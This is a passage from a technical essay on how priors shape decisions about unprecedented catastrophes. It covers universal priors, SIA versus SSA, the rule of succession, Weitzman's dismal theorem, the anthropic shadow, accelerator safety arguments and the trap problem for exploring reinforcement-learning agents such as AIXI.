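In the worked example, the agents that start at 0.01% and 50% are 9.2 nats apart, or about 13 bits. That gap is enough for one to act at once while the other asks for 691 trials. Whether the gap is large depends on how far apart the priors of capable systems could be.

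Even universal priors, which their advocates hoped would be objective, can be much further apart than that. The reason is that a program's length, and so its weight in the prior, depends on the programming language. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the standard inequality. Let U and M be two machines, and suppose that U can imitate M after reading an interpreter ℓ bits long. Then, for any data,

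U's probability for the data > 2^(−ℓ) × M's probability for the data

So M can never out-predict U by more than ℓ bits in total, and the interpreter's length can be read as an amount of evidence. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by up to the sum of the interpreter lengths in both directions, since one language may favour the first hypothesis while the other favours the second. If each interpreter is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the odds may differ by up to 200 bits, which is 139 nats, or the evidence from nearly 14,000 clean trials.

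This is an upper limit, and two sensible languages might agree closely about most everyday hypotheses, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two universal priors give to a particular sequence can be anything, depending on the machines.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter discuss an attempt to rule out strange machines by identifying "natural" ones, based on how easily each machine can simulate the others. The attempt failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist. Requiring a short interpreter on some reference machine leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter also built deliberately bad machines, including one with a "dogmatic prior" that can keep an agent from exploring. Dominitz and Manski object to the whole approach. They know of no serious foundation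 for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they conjecture that superintelligent machines might disagree about what counts as simple.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal priors usually reply that these differences disappear with enough data. When critics object that no machine can compute a universal prior, defenders reply that machines can compute approximations. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two replies conflict. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case their differences need not disappear with more data.

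In an example adapted from one of Neth's notes, one agent treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and so gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s. Another agent gives that run positive probability. After a thousand 0s, the first agent still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0, while the second is almost certain it will be 0. Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one agent gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same data.

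Defenders could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would abandon the aim of learning every computable pattern. They could also say that the approximation is just a tool for reporting the agent's real, uncomputable probabilities, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have such probabilities.

The dilemma shows that permanent disagreement is possible, though not that it is likely. An agent with a deadline has a problem even if it can somehow use a true universal prior. Neth compares a "natural" machine, on which an endless run of 0s has a shorter program than a run that switches to 1s, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the switching sequence has the shorter program. Agents using these machines will eventually agree, but before then they can make opposite predictions about the next bit.

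Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the best answer so far in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They measure a program's length for a reasoner that can look things up, rather than seeking an absolute standard of simplicity. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can point to it in a few characters. Similarly, if a system can download another system's programming language, the interpreter adds only the bits needed to specify where to find it. They prove that any rival's predictive advantage over a universal prior of this kind is at most the extra information the rival's program contains about the data, up to a constant.

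This greatly weakens the worry about eccentric languages, at least for systems with access to the same internet, but it doesn't remove the differences that matter for an early decision. The proof assumes unlimited computing time and, like Solomonoff's theorem, doesn't establish when the errors will occur. Small differences in length also remain. Picking one item out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, which is the entire difference between the agent that acts immediately and the agent that asks for 691 trials.

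### Counting observers

Two systems that use the same language could still disagree about anthropics. One might accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), the disputed principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The other might accept its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which a reasoner treats itself as randomly selected from the observers who actually exist.

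Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 2,000 trillion, with equal prior probability. A person alive today is among the first 200 billion. Everyone is born that early if the future is short, but only one person in 10,000 is if the future is long. Someone who follows SSA and counts all humans as the relevant group therefore lowers the probability of the long future from 50% to about 0.01%. Someone who follows SIA makes the same adjustment but also gives the long future 10,000 times more weight because it contains more people. The two effects cancel, so the probability stays at 50%.

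The SSA and SIA reasoners hold the two extreme priors from the worked example. The SSA reasoner would immediately take an act that gains 1 now but loses 1,000 if humanity has a long future, while the SIA reasoner would first need 6.9 nats of evidence that the future will be short. New evidence, such as about asteroid risk, would usually move both by the same amount, leaving them 9.2 nats apart. Enough of it could bring them to the same decision, but it is hard to see what experiment would show which of them counts observers correctly.

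Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is the better view and that the debate has important implications for the size of humanity's future. The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Before they can run the deciding experiment, the philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely, a prior advantage of nearly 28 nats. Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd, but Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting it.

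If careful people who know all the arguments disagree by this much, capable machines might too. A system could split its confidence between the principles. If it averaged the two probabilities equally, it would give the long future a probability of about 25% and would need 5.8 nats of evidence before acting. A little doubt about SSA therefore removes most of the danger in this example.

### What trained language models assume

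A language model's prior comes from its training data and training method, and researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, did this for several small open models by asking for the result of a coin toss in 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training mostly kept the probability of heads between 60% and 80%, whatever bias they were told the coin had. Greater size did not correct the prior in a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

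Showing the models sample tosses worked better than giving them instructions. Three tosses improved the estimates considerably, though even 100 did not correct them fully. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors, since the models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The models also gave recent tosses more weight than older ones, which is sensible if the coin's bias may change but limits how confident a system can become. If an agent in the worked example discounted its log-odds by 1% after each trial, they could never fall more than 1 nat below even odds, and the agent would never be reassured enough to act.

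Other work suggests that updating improves with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) compared pretrained-only models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones changed their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open models sequences from 40 artificial processes with hidden states, and could read something close to the correct posterior over those states from the models' internal activity. They then altered this information directly to test whether the models use it. Predictions stayed about as good as an unaltered model's, while control interventions made them much worse. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on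 evidence in a prompt, although suitable tools let them make complex updates.

Most of this evidence is about updating, but when there is a deadline, the prior can matter more. There are only hints about what prior a trained network has. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that training a network to keep its weights small acts as a strong prior in favour of short programs. If so, trained networks may have something like a universal prior, which raises the question of which programming language program length is measured in.

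Different companies' models may also have similar priors. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) used language models in place of human experts to estimate how strongly various factors affect an outcome. It tested six models from three providers, each with and without extended reasoning. The paper warns against treating the twelve sets of answers as independent, partly because the providers train on overlapping text from the web. Shared training data should keep the models' priors from differing as much as the theory allows. But if the models all underestimate the same danger, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

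### Does capability guarantee good beliefs?

Bostrom grants that a system with badly broken standards of evidence could not do much damage. A bad prior might seem harmless for the same reason, since training would penalise the system's mistakes and developers would replace the prior with a better one.

A toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues shows that this kind of selection determines survivors' answers only on the tests they have faced, and that their answers to new tests depend on the starting population. Each creature follows a fixed rule that turns any whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. Each day, every creature is tested on the same number and survives only if its rule returns that number unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's rule returns those three numbers unchanged. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal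 proportions, only one survivor in 19 will pass a new test on 0, which is no better than chance. If the original population favoured simple rules, many more will pass, because "return the same number" is a simple rule.

Real systems do well on problems they have never seen, which is strong evidence that their starting assumptions will also work on similar problems. A system that correctly predicts the strength of a thousand unfamiliar alloys will probably be right about the next. But this success doesn't show that those assumptions will work on every untested question. A system could master chemistry, law and software under either SSA or SIA, because success in those fields doesn't depend on which principle is correct.

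Selection can also favor the wrong belief when tests are few. Suppose that developers compare two systems on separate decisions like the one in the worked example, and that 1% of the acts are dangerous. An overconfident system always accepts, and a cautious one always declines. Accepting loses about 9 points per decision on average. Yet after ten decisions there is a 90% chance that no disaster has happened and the overconfident system is ahead by ten points to nil. The chance that no disaster has happened falls to 37% after 100 decisions and about 0.004% after 1,000. Developers would probably choose the worse system after ten tests, but would almost certainly find the problem with thousands of realistic ones. They could add simulated disasters to the training, but their choice of how common to make them would reflect their own prior.

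Even a lot of feedback on choices doesn't fully determine beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a small model that had to learn a traveller's preferences over five rounds of flight recommendations. The first copy was trained on the flights that travellers preferred, and the second on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. The second copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, against 69% for the first, and its internal estimates of the traveller's preferences were also closer to the ideal ones. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted those estimates into the first copy, its recommendations improved. This is one narrow task, but it shows that training on correct answers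 can leave a system with worse beliefs than training on well-reasoned guesses.

The argument from capability is therefore good for beliefs that affect many decisions with visible results. It is much weaker for a belief about the probability of an unprecedented disaster, because developers have no record of such disasters to test it against.

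## What can be inferred about a catastrophe that has never happened?

The most direct evidence about a disaster that has never happened is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of disaster, and all n trials so far have been safe. The probability of this record is (1 − p)^n, which is tiny if p is much larger than 1 ÷ n and close to 1 if p is much smaller. A clean record is therefore good evidence against risks much larger than 1 ÷ n, but almost none against risks much smaller than that.

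### A thousand safe trials

Statisticians can summarize a clean record without a prior by finding the value of p, the chance of catastrophe per trial, at which n safe trials in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3 ÷ n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is called the "rule of three". After 1,000 safe trials, the upper limit on p is about 0.3%.

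An agent that has to make a choice needs a probability as well as a limit, and for that it needs a prior over p. Pierre-Simon Laplace's answer in the eighteenth century was to treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior density of p = (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n

chance of disaster on the next trial = average of p under that density = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record without failures. Other priors give other answers from the same 1,000 safe trials.

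| Prior over p | Risk on the next trial | Chance of a disaster in the next 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice with more weight near 0 and 1 | 0.05% | 29% |
| Equal weight on each power of ten, down to one in a billion | 0.0075% | 5% |
| Half on "impossible", half uniform | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

The last figure is so low because a clean record has an average probability of only 1 in 1,001 under the uniform half of the prior, but is certain if disaster is impossible. After such a record, the probability that disaster is possible at all is 1 in 1,002. If it is possible, the chance of it happening on the next trial is also 1 in 1,002, so the overall risk is the product of the two.

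If another trial would gain 1 unit and a disaster would lose 100,000, the agent should go ahead only when the risk is below about 0.001%. It would stop under any of the first three priors and continue under the fourth.

High stakes also require more trials here than in the earlier example of small trials. There, the number needed grew only with the logarithm of the possible loss, because each trial of a dangerous act had a known chance of about 1% of revealing the danger. When the chance is unknown, no number of safe trials can rule out very small values. An agent with a uniform prior needs about 100,000 safe trials before it will risk a loss of 100,000, and about a million before it will risk a loss of a million.

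The agent also has to decide which past events count as trials. For a new kind of self-replicating machine, it could count every machine ever built, or none. If it counts none, the rule of succession gives a one-half chance of disaster, which comes entirely from the prior. Forecasters can sometimes use evidence from similar cases. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes work by the information theorist Alon Orlitsky predicting terrorist attacks in about 12,000 cities, including cities with few or no attacks in a given year. The predictions matched the actual numbers well, but no comparable set of records exists for civilizations.

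### When rival theories predict the same history

Safe trials provide at least a little evidence that an act is safe if a dangerous act might have failed in one of them. They provide no evidence for choosing between two hypotheses that differ only about the catastrophe, because both give the safe trials the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for the engineer's beam.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of a huge asteroid strike is canonical even though nobody has ever seen one, because astronomers keep collecting data on orbits and everyone agrees how orbits lead to collisions. The essay argues that the risk of AI killing everyone is not canonical. Both optimists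 and pessimists expected another year without a catastrophe, so such a year does little to bring their estimates together.

The essay argues that averaging over many theories does not solve the problem, because a change of framework, like a change of programming language in a universal prior, can favour a whole group of theories at once. For example, suppose the risk is 90% under one group of theories and 2% under another. The average is about 89.9% in a language that makes the first group 10 bits shorter than the second, and about 2.1% in a language that makes it 10 bits longer. The essay concedes that the length of the interpreters between the languages limits this gap.

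New evidence may not bring the two sides together either. If an AI model discovers many serious software vulnerabilities, one side may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while the other may expect the warning to lead to better regulation. The essay models the gap between the two sides as a random walk, in which the gap never reliably closes if at least half of the evidence widens it. That share is an assumption, so the model shows only a possible pattern of disagreement.

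A separate argument concerns definitions. If the catastrophe is defined as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", a program that classifies simulated futures will misclassify some of them, because it has to stop after a finite time and humanity could still recover after that. This is a problem for permanent outcomes, but not for a question with a date, such as whether humans will be extinct by 2100.

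One commenter asked the author to imagine a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see a Moon-sized one approaching. They could work out what would happen from physics and geology. The commenter thought the same is true of AI, since arguments about it depend on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can check, and added that an ideal reasoner could even simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence, atom by atom. The author replied that the inhabitants already agree on how meteors do damage, whereas people dispute how AI would do it. Unlimited computing power doesn't supply missing data, and an ideal reasoner would still be unsure which laws to simulate.

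The commenter seems to have the stronger argument about AI. The essay's conclusion follows if rival theories fit all the available evidence equally well, but the essay only assumes that they do. Theories about how AI systems will behave usually make different predictions about systems that already exist, and the physics of computers is not in serious doubt. A superintelligence would mainly lack the computing power to work out the consequences. The author's reply is stronger for a physics experiment at energies nobody has studied, where the laws may be unknown.

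The essay's remedy is to look for precursors. If both sides agree in advance that a pandemic must begin with sustained transmission between people, and on what seeing such transmission would mean, its presence or absence becomes evidence.

### The dismal theorem

Even when every observation is informative, the prior can keep its influence over the extremes. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Let Y be the growth in the logarithm of consumption over that period, so that a catastrophe is a large negative Y. An extra unit is worth more to people who have become poor, and in Weitzman's model its expected value is proportional to the average of

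exp(−ηY)

where η measures aversion to risk and is typically about 2. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average is finite, because the probability of a huge loss shrinks faster than exp(−ηY) grows.

But people don't know the spread. They have to estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior, which Weitzman takes to be proportional to 1 ÷ s^k for a spread of s. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. For a very large loss of size y,

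probability density ≈ constant ÷ y^(n + k)

value of an extra unit = exp(ηy)

An exponential eventually outgrows any fixed power, so the expected value is infinite for every finite n. With 30 observations and a common choice of prior, a loss of ten standard deviations is about three trillion times as likely under the Student-t distribution as under the bell curve. With 1,000 observations it is only about 11 times as likely, but for a loss of 30 standard deviations the ratio is again enormous.

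Weitzman avoids an infinite expected value by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society values its own survival. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. Once the minimum is fixed, enough data will bring the expected value to its correct level. But the "dismal theorem" states that for any fixed amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises. A prior that treats very large spreads as unlikely enough would avoid this result, but Weitzman points out that the answer would then depend heavily on that prior.

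William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports one of his counterexamples. By the theorem's logic, the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, but it was spending perhaps $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. Actual spending is weak evidence of what people ought to spend, but few would defend spending $10 trillion. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

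With 1,000 relevant observations, the Student-t distribution gives a loss of 30 standard deviations a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power 141, which is too small for any plausible finite loss to matter. Estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe becomes a serious problem when relevant observations are few and the possible loss is enormous, as they would be for many of the choices considered here. A superintelligence could set a limit on how bad any outcome can be, but its decision might then depend on the limit it chose.

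### Survivors and their records

There is a further complication if the catastrophe would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate such risks, because they can only ever look back on a history that they survived. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The probability that there was an eruption in a given period, if people survived it, is

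(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1 ÷ 11

Survivors would therefore find eruptions in about 9% of past periods, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't be used to reliably estimate the chance of events that nobody could survive. They think the bias affects risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates depend on records found on Earth.

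Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors should expect their records to contain fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but the fact that they survived is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. The algebra is short. If p is the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one, then

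probability of k eruptions in n periods, all survived = (number of ways to place them) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect how those values compare. The rest of the expression is the formula for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses.

Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 periods, and that the eruption rate is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Survival alone favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Among survivors, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio that one head in 11 tosses would give for a coin with the same two possible rates of heads.

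Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. Unlike humans, the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but both know the same facts about eruptions, so it is hard to see why they should reach different conclusions. Thomas admits that the argument depends on a contested choice about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, which is also at issue between SIA and SSA. Someone who refused to count survival as evidence would keep the factor of 3.9 and discard the factor of 281. As the record grew longer, that person's estimate would settle at 5.5 times Thomas's in this example, so more geological evidence would not close the gap.

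Some writers still accept the anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100. But it warns that a natural catastrophe may be overdue, and that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to bound the rate of cosmic disasters without relying on the Earth's survival. For most disasters, they could use evidence from other planets and stars. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and some stars are more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it before it arrived.

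Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often disasters such as vacuum decay could happen. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They used a model of planet formation to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than about once per billion years in any one place.

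In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of this argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so the planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could sterilize a region before any planet had formed there.

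If Thomas is right, the indirect approach was unnecessary. Thomas treats the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as an ordinary record of survival and concludes with 95% confidence that vacuum decay happens less than once in about 4.5 billion years. This bound is another use of the rule of three, since 13.7 divided by 3 is about 4.6.

### When the safety argument is the weak point

These bounds had a practical use, because some people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One worry was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York might create "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. The main reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that these natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as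 artificial ones, and on that basis put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. Kent argued that the Brookhaven safety report supported a factor of only 10 on its most cautious assumptions, and that even a risk of one in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when the whole human future is at stake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general criticism of such tiny numbers. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

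P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Replacing that figure with 10^−20 would barely change the overall risk, because the chance of a flawed argument is far larger.

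A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The estimate of the risk from strange matter at RHIC, two in a billion per year, took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

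Ord and colleagues also point out that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case did not account for observation selection. If Thomas is right, this omission was not a mistake. But when experts can disagree for two decades about whether a step in an argument is valid, nobody should trust the conclusion to one part in a billion.

When a risk estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument behind it could mean the true risk is lower just as easily as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. One objection is that, by this reasoning, no one should drop a pencil, since no argument for its safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

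The formula's weakest point is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, because, as Ord and colleagues agree, it is the hardest term to estimate. Someone who put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand would get an overall risk of about two in a billion, which is about 500 times lower, and neither person has data that could show who is right. The LHC has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010 without causing a disaster, but by the rule of three, about 15 safe years only put an upper bound of 20% on the annual risk.

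A second argument that would still hold if the first one failed helps more. The 2008 safety analysis for black holes at the LHC had three arguments of this kind. Several theories imply that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, any dangerous ones would already have destroyed the Earth when cosmic rays produced them, unless they quickly lost their electric charge, which present physics makes unlikely. If they did lose it, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

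### What a superintelligence could do better

Ord and colleagues argue that a safety argument can fail through errors of calculation, modelling or theory. A superintelligence could nearly eliminate calculation errors by checking its proofs mechanically, and it would probably build better models too. But a proof that passes every check can still rest on the wrong physics. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Better arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

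A superintelligence could also learn from near misses, though a count of them alone may provide little evidence. Suppose that 100,000 operations have produced 50 near misses and no disasters. With uniform priors, the chance of a near miss on the next operation is about 0.05%, and the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster is 1 in 52. Multiplying the two puts the chance of a disaster on the next operation at about one in 100,000, nearly the same as if nobody had recorded the near misses. Near misses become valuable when the system understands what stopped each one from getting worse and can estimate how often that would fail.

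Component failures can be used to estimate the risk of a disaster without running the whole system millions of times. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails in 1% of tests, the risk is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. But suppose a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables all three once in every 1,000 operations. Each safeguard could still fail 1% of the time overall, so testing them separately would give the same results, but the true risk would be about 1,000 times higher. A superintelligence might think of the power cut and test the safeguards together, but it could not test for a shared cause it had not imagined unless it ran the whole system often enough for that cause to appear by chance.

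Simulation can reveal consequences that nobody foresaw, but only of the processes that its designers included. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 because they had left out reactions involving lithium-7. They were among the best physicists in the world, understood the underlying theory, and knew the stakes were high. A superintelligence would make fewer such omissions, but to estimate how many remained, it would have to rely on its record on problems where someone could check the answer.

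Theory can extend evidence furthest, because it connects a proposed act to events that have already happened elsewhere. A superintelligence might search the sky for natural versions of an experiment far more thoroughly than people have. It would still have to assume that the natural and artificial versions are alike in the relevant ways, and they may not be. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary target produces fast debris, while a head-on collision in an accelerator can leave slow debris that has more time to interact with the matter around it. Disasters that become possible only with a new technology may have no natural version. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude such disasters from their bound, and give engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology as examples.

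## Can an agent learn safely by trying things out?

When records, simulations and theory leave a question open, an agent can try something and see what happens. Developers train many AI systems this way, using reinforcement learning. The system acts, receives an observation and a reward, and gradually learns which actions bring more reward. But the theorems about prediction give weaker guarantees for an agent that chooses part of its own data, because it never sees what the actions it rejected would have led to.

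The best-studied idealisation of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI puts a universal prior over all the computable environments it might be in, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI may still do badly in the environment it is actually in.

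AIXI keeps part of Solomonoff's guarantee. Call a rule that gives an action for every possible history a policy. While AIXI follows its policy,

value it expects from the policy − value the policy really has → 0, with probability 1

AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this doesn't extend to policies it might have followed but didn't. A commuter who takes the same road every day learns how long that road takes but nothing about the other roads.

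### What counts as learning to act well

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its expected rewards from now on, with less weight on later ones. A value of 1 means the maximum reward forever, and 0 means no reward at all.

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, which lets it recover from every mistake. A trap is a situation the agent can enter but not leave, and in which it can never do well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) complains that much of the field studies only ergodic environments, where nothing is really dangerous.

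One way to judge an agent is by its regret:

regret after m steps = expected total reward of the best policy from the start − expected total reward of the agent

An agent learns successfully by this standard if its regret grows more slowly than m, since its average loss per step then shrinks to zero. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites a bound for ergodic environments with S states and A actions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most proportional to

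d × S × √(A × m)

where d measures how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from one state to any other. If one of the states is a trap, no number of steps leads out of it. Then d is infinite and the bound is useless.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it might be in,

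best value achievable from the agent's present position − agent's own value from there → 0, with probability 1

The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero. In both versions the comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up. If the agent is in a trap where every policy has a value of zero, the gap is also zero, so the agent counts as optimal.

### Two doors

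The simplest example of a trap, which Leike takes from a 2005 book by Hutter, amounts to a choice between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent has to choose before it has seen anything, and it can't come back.

| Agent's rule | Regret after m steps if the left door is good | Regret after m steps if the right door is good |
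|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | m |
| Go right | m | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | m ÷ 2 | m ÷ 2 |

No rule keeps regret growing more slowly than m in both environments. A Bayesian agent goes left if its prior gives the left door a 51% chance of being the good one, and right if the chance is 49%, so a difference of two percentage points determines its whole future. Under a universal prior, a one-bit difference in program length is more than enough to determine which door it takes, and that difference may depend only on the programming language.

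The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward behind the door. Its beliefs converge to certainty in a single step, but too late to help it choose. From then on it also counts as asymptotically optimal, whichever door it took. The agent that had to bet on a coin after one toss could have benefited from seeing more tosses. Here, nothing the agent can observe beforehand would help it choose, so a more intelligent agent would do no better.

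### When the agent stops exploring

Most choices allow some experimenting first, so an agent has to decide how much is worthwhile. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is. Such an agent may eventually stop exploring because its current strategy seems good enough.

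Cohen and colleagues give a small example, which is easy to picture with two buttons. The left button always pays 1/2. The right button pays nothing until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the right button's never paying, and

1 ÷ (2 × (i + 1) × (i + 2))

to its starting to pay at step i. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. At step 0, the right button has a one-in-four chance of paying at once. If the agent presses it and goes back to the left button after a failure, its expected value is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.59. Pressing only the left button would give 0.5, so the agent explores.

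Now suppose the agent presses the right button at step 100 and gets nothing. It then gives only one chance in 103 to the button's ever paying. One more try, whenever it came, would have an expected value of at most

(102 ÷ 103) × 0.45 + (1 ÷ 103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the right button again. It learns nothing about the right button by pressing the left one, so its opinion doesn't change. If the right button starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will collect half of the available reward forever.

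Leike's version of the general proof uses an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and exploring leads down a long corridor without rewards. The later the agent enters the corridor, the larger a share it takes up of the future the agent cares about. If the agent kept exploring, its real value on those occasions would approach 0, and so would the value it expects, by the guarantee about its own policy. But the environment involves no chance, so the agent's probability for it never falls below the prior, w. Playing safe there has a value of 1/2, so the agent can always expect at least w ÷ 2. This contradicts an expected value that approaches 0, so the agent must stop exploring at some point. A second environment could be identical up to that point but have a corridor that leads to a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so in the second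 it loses half of the available value forever.

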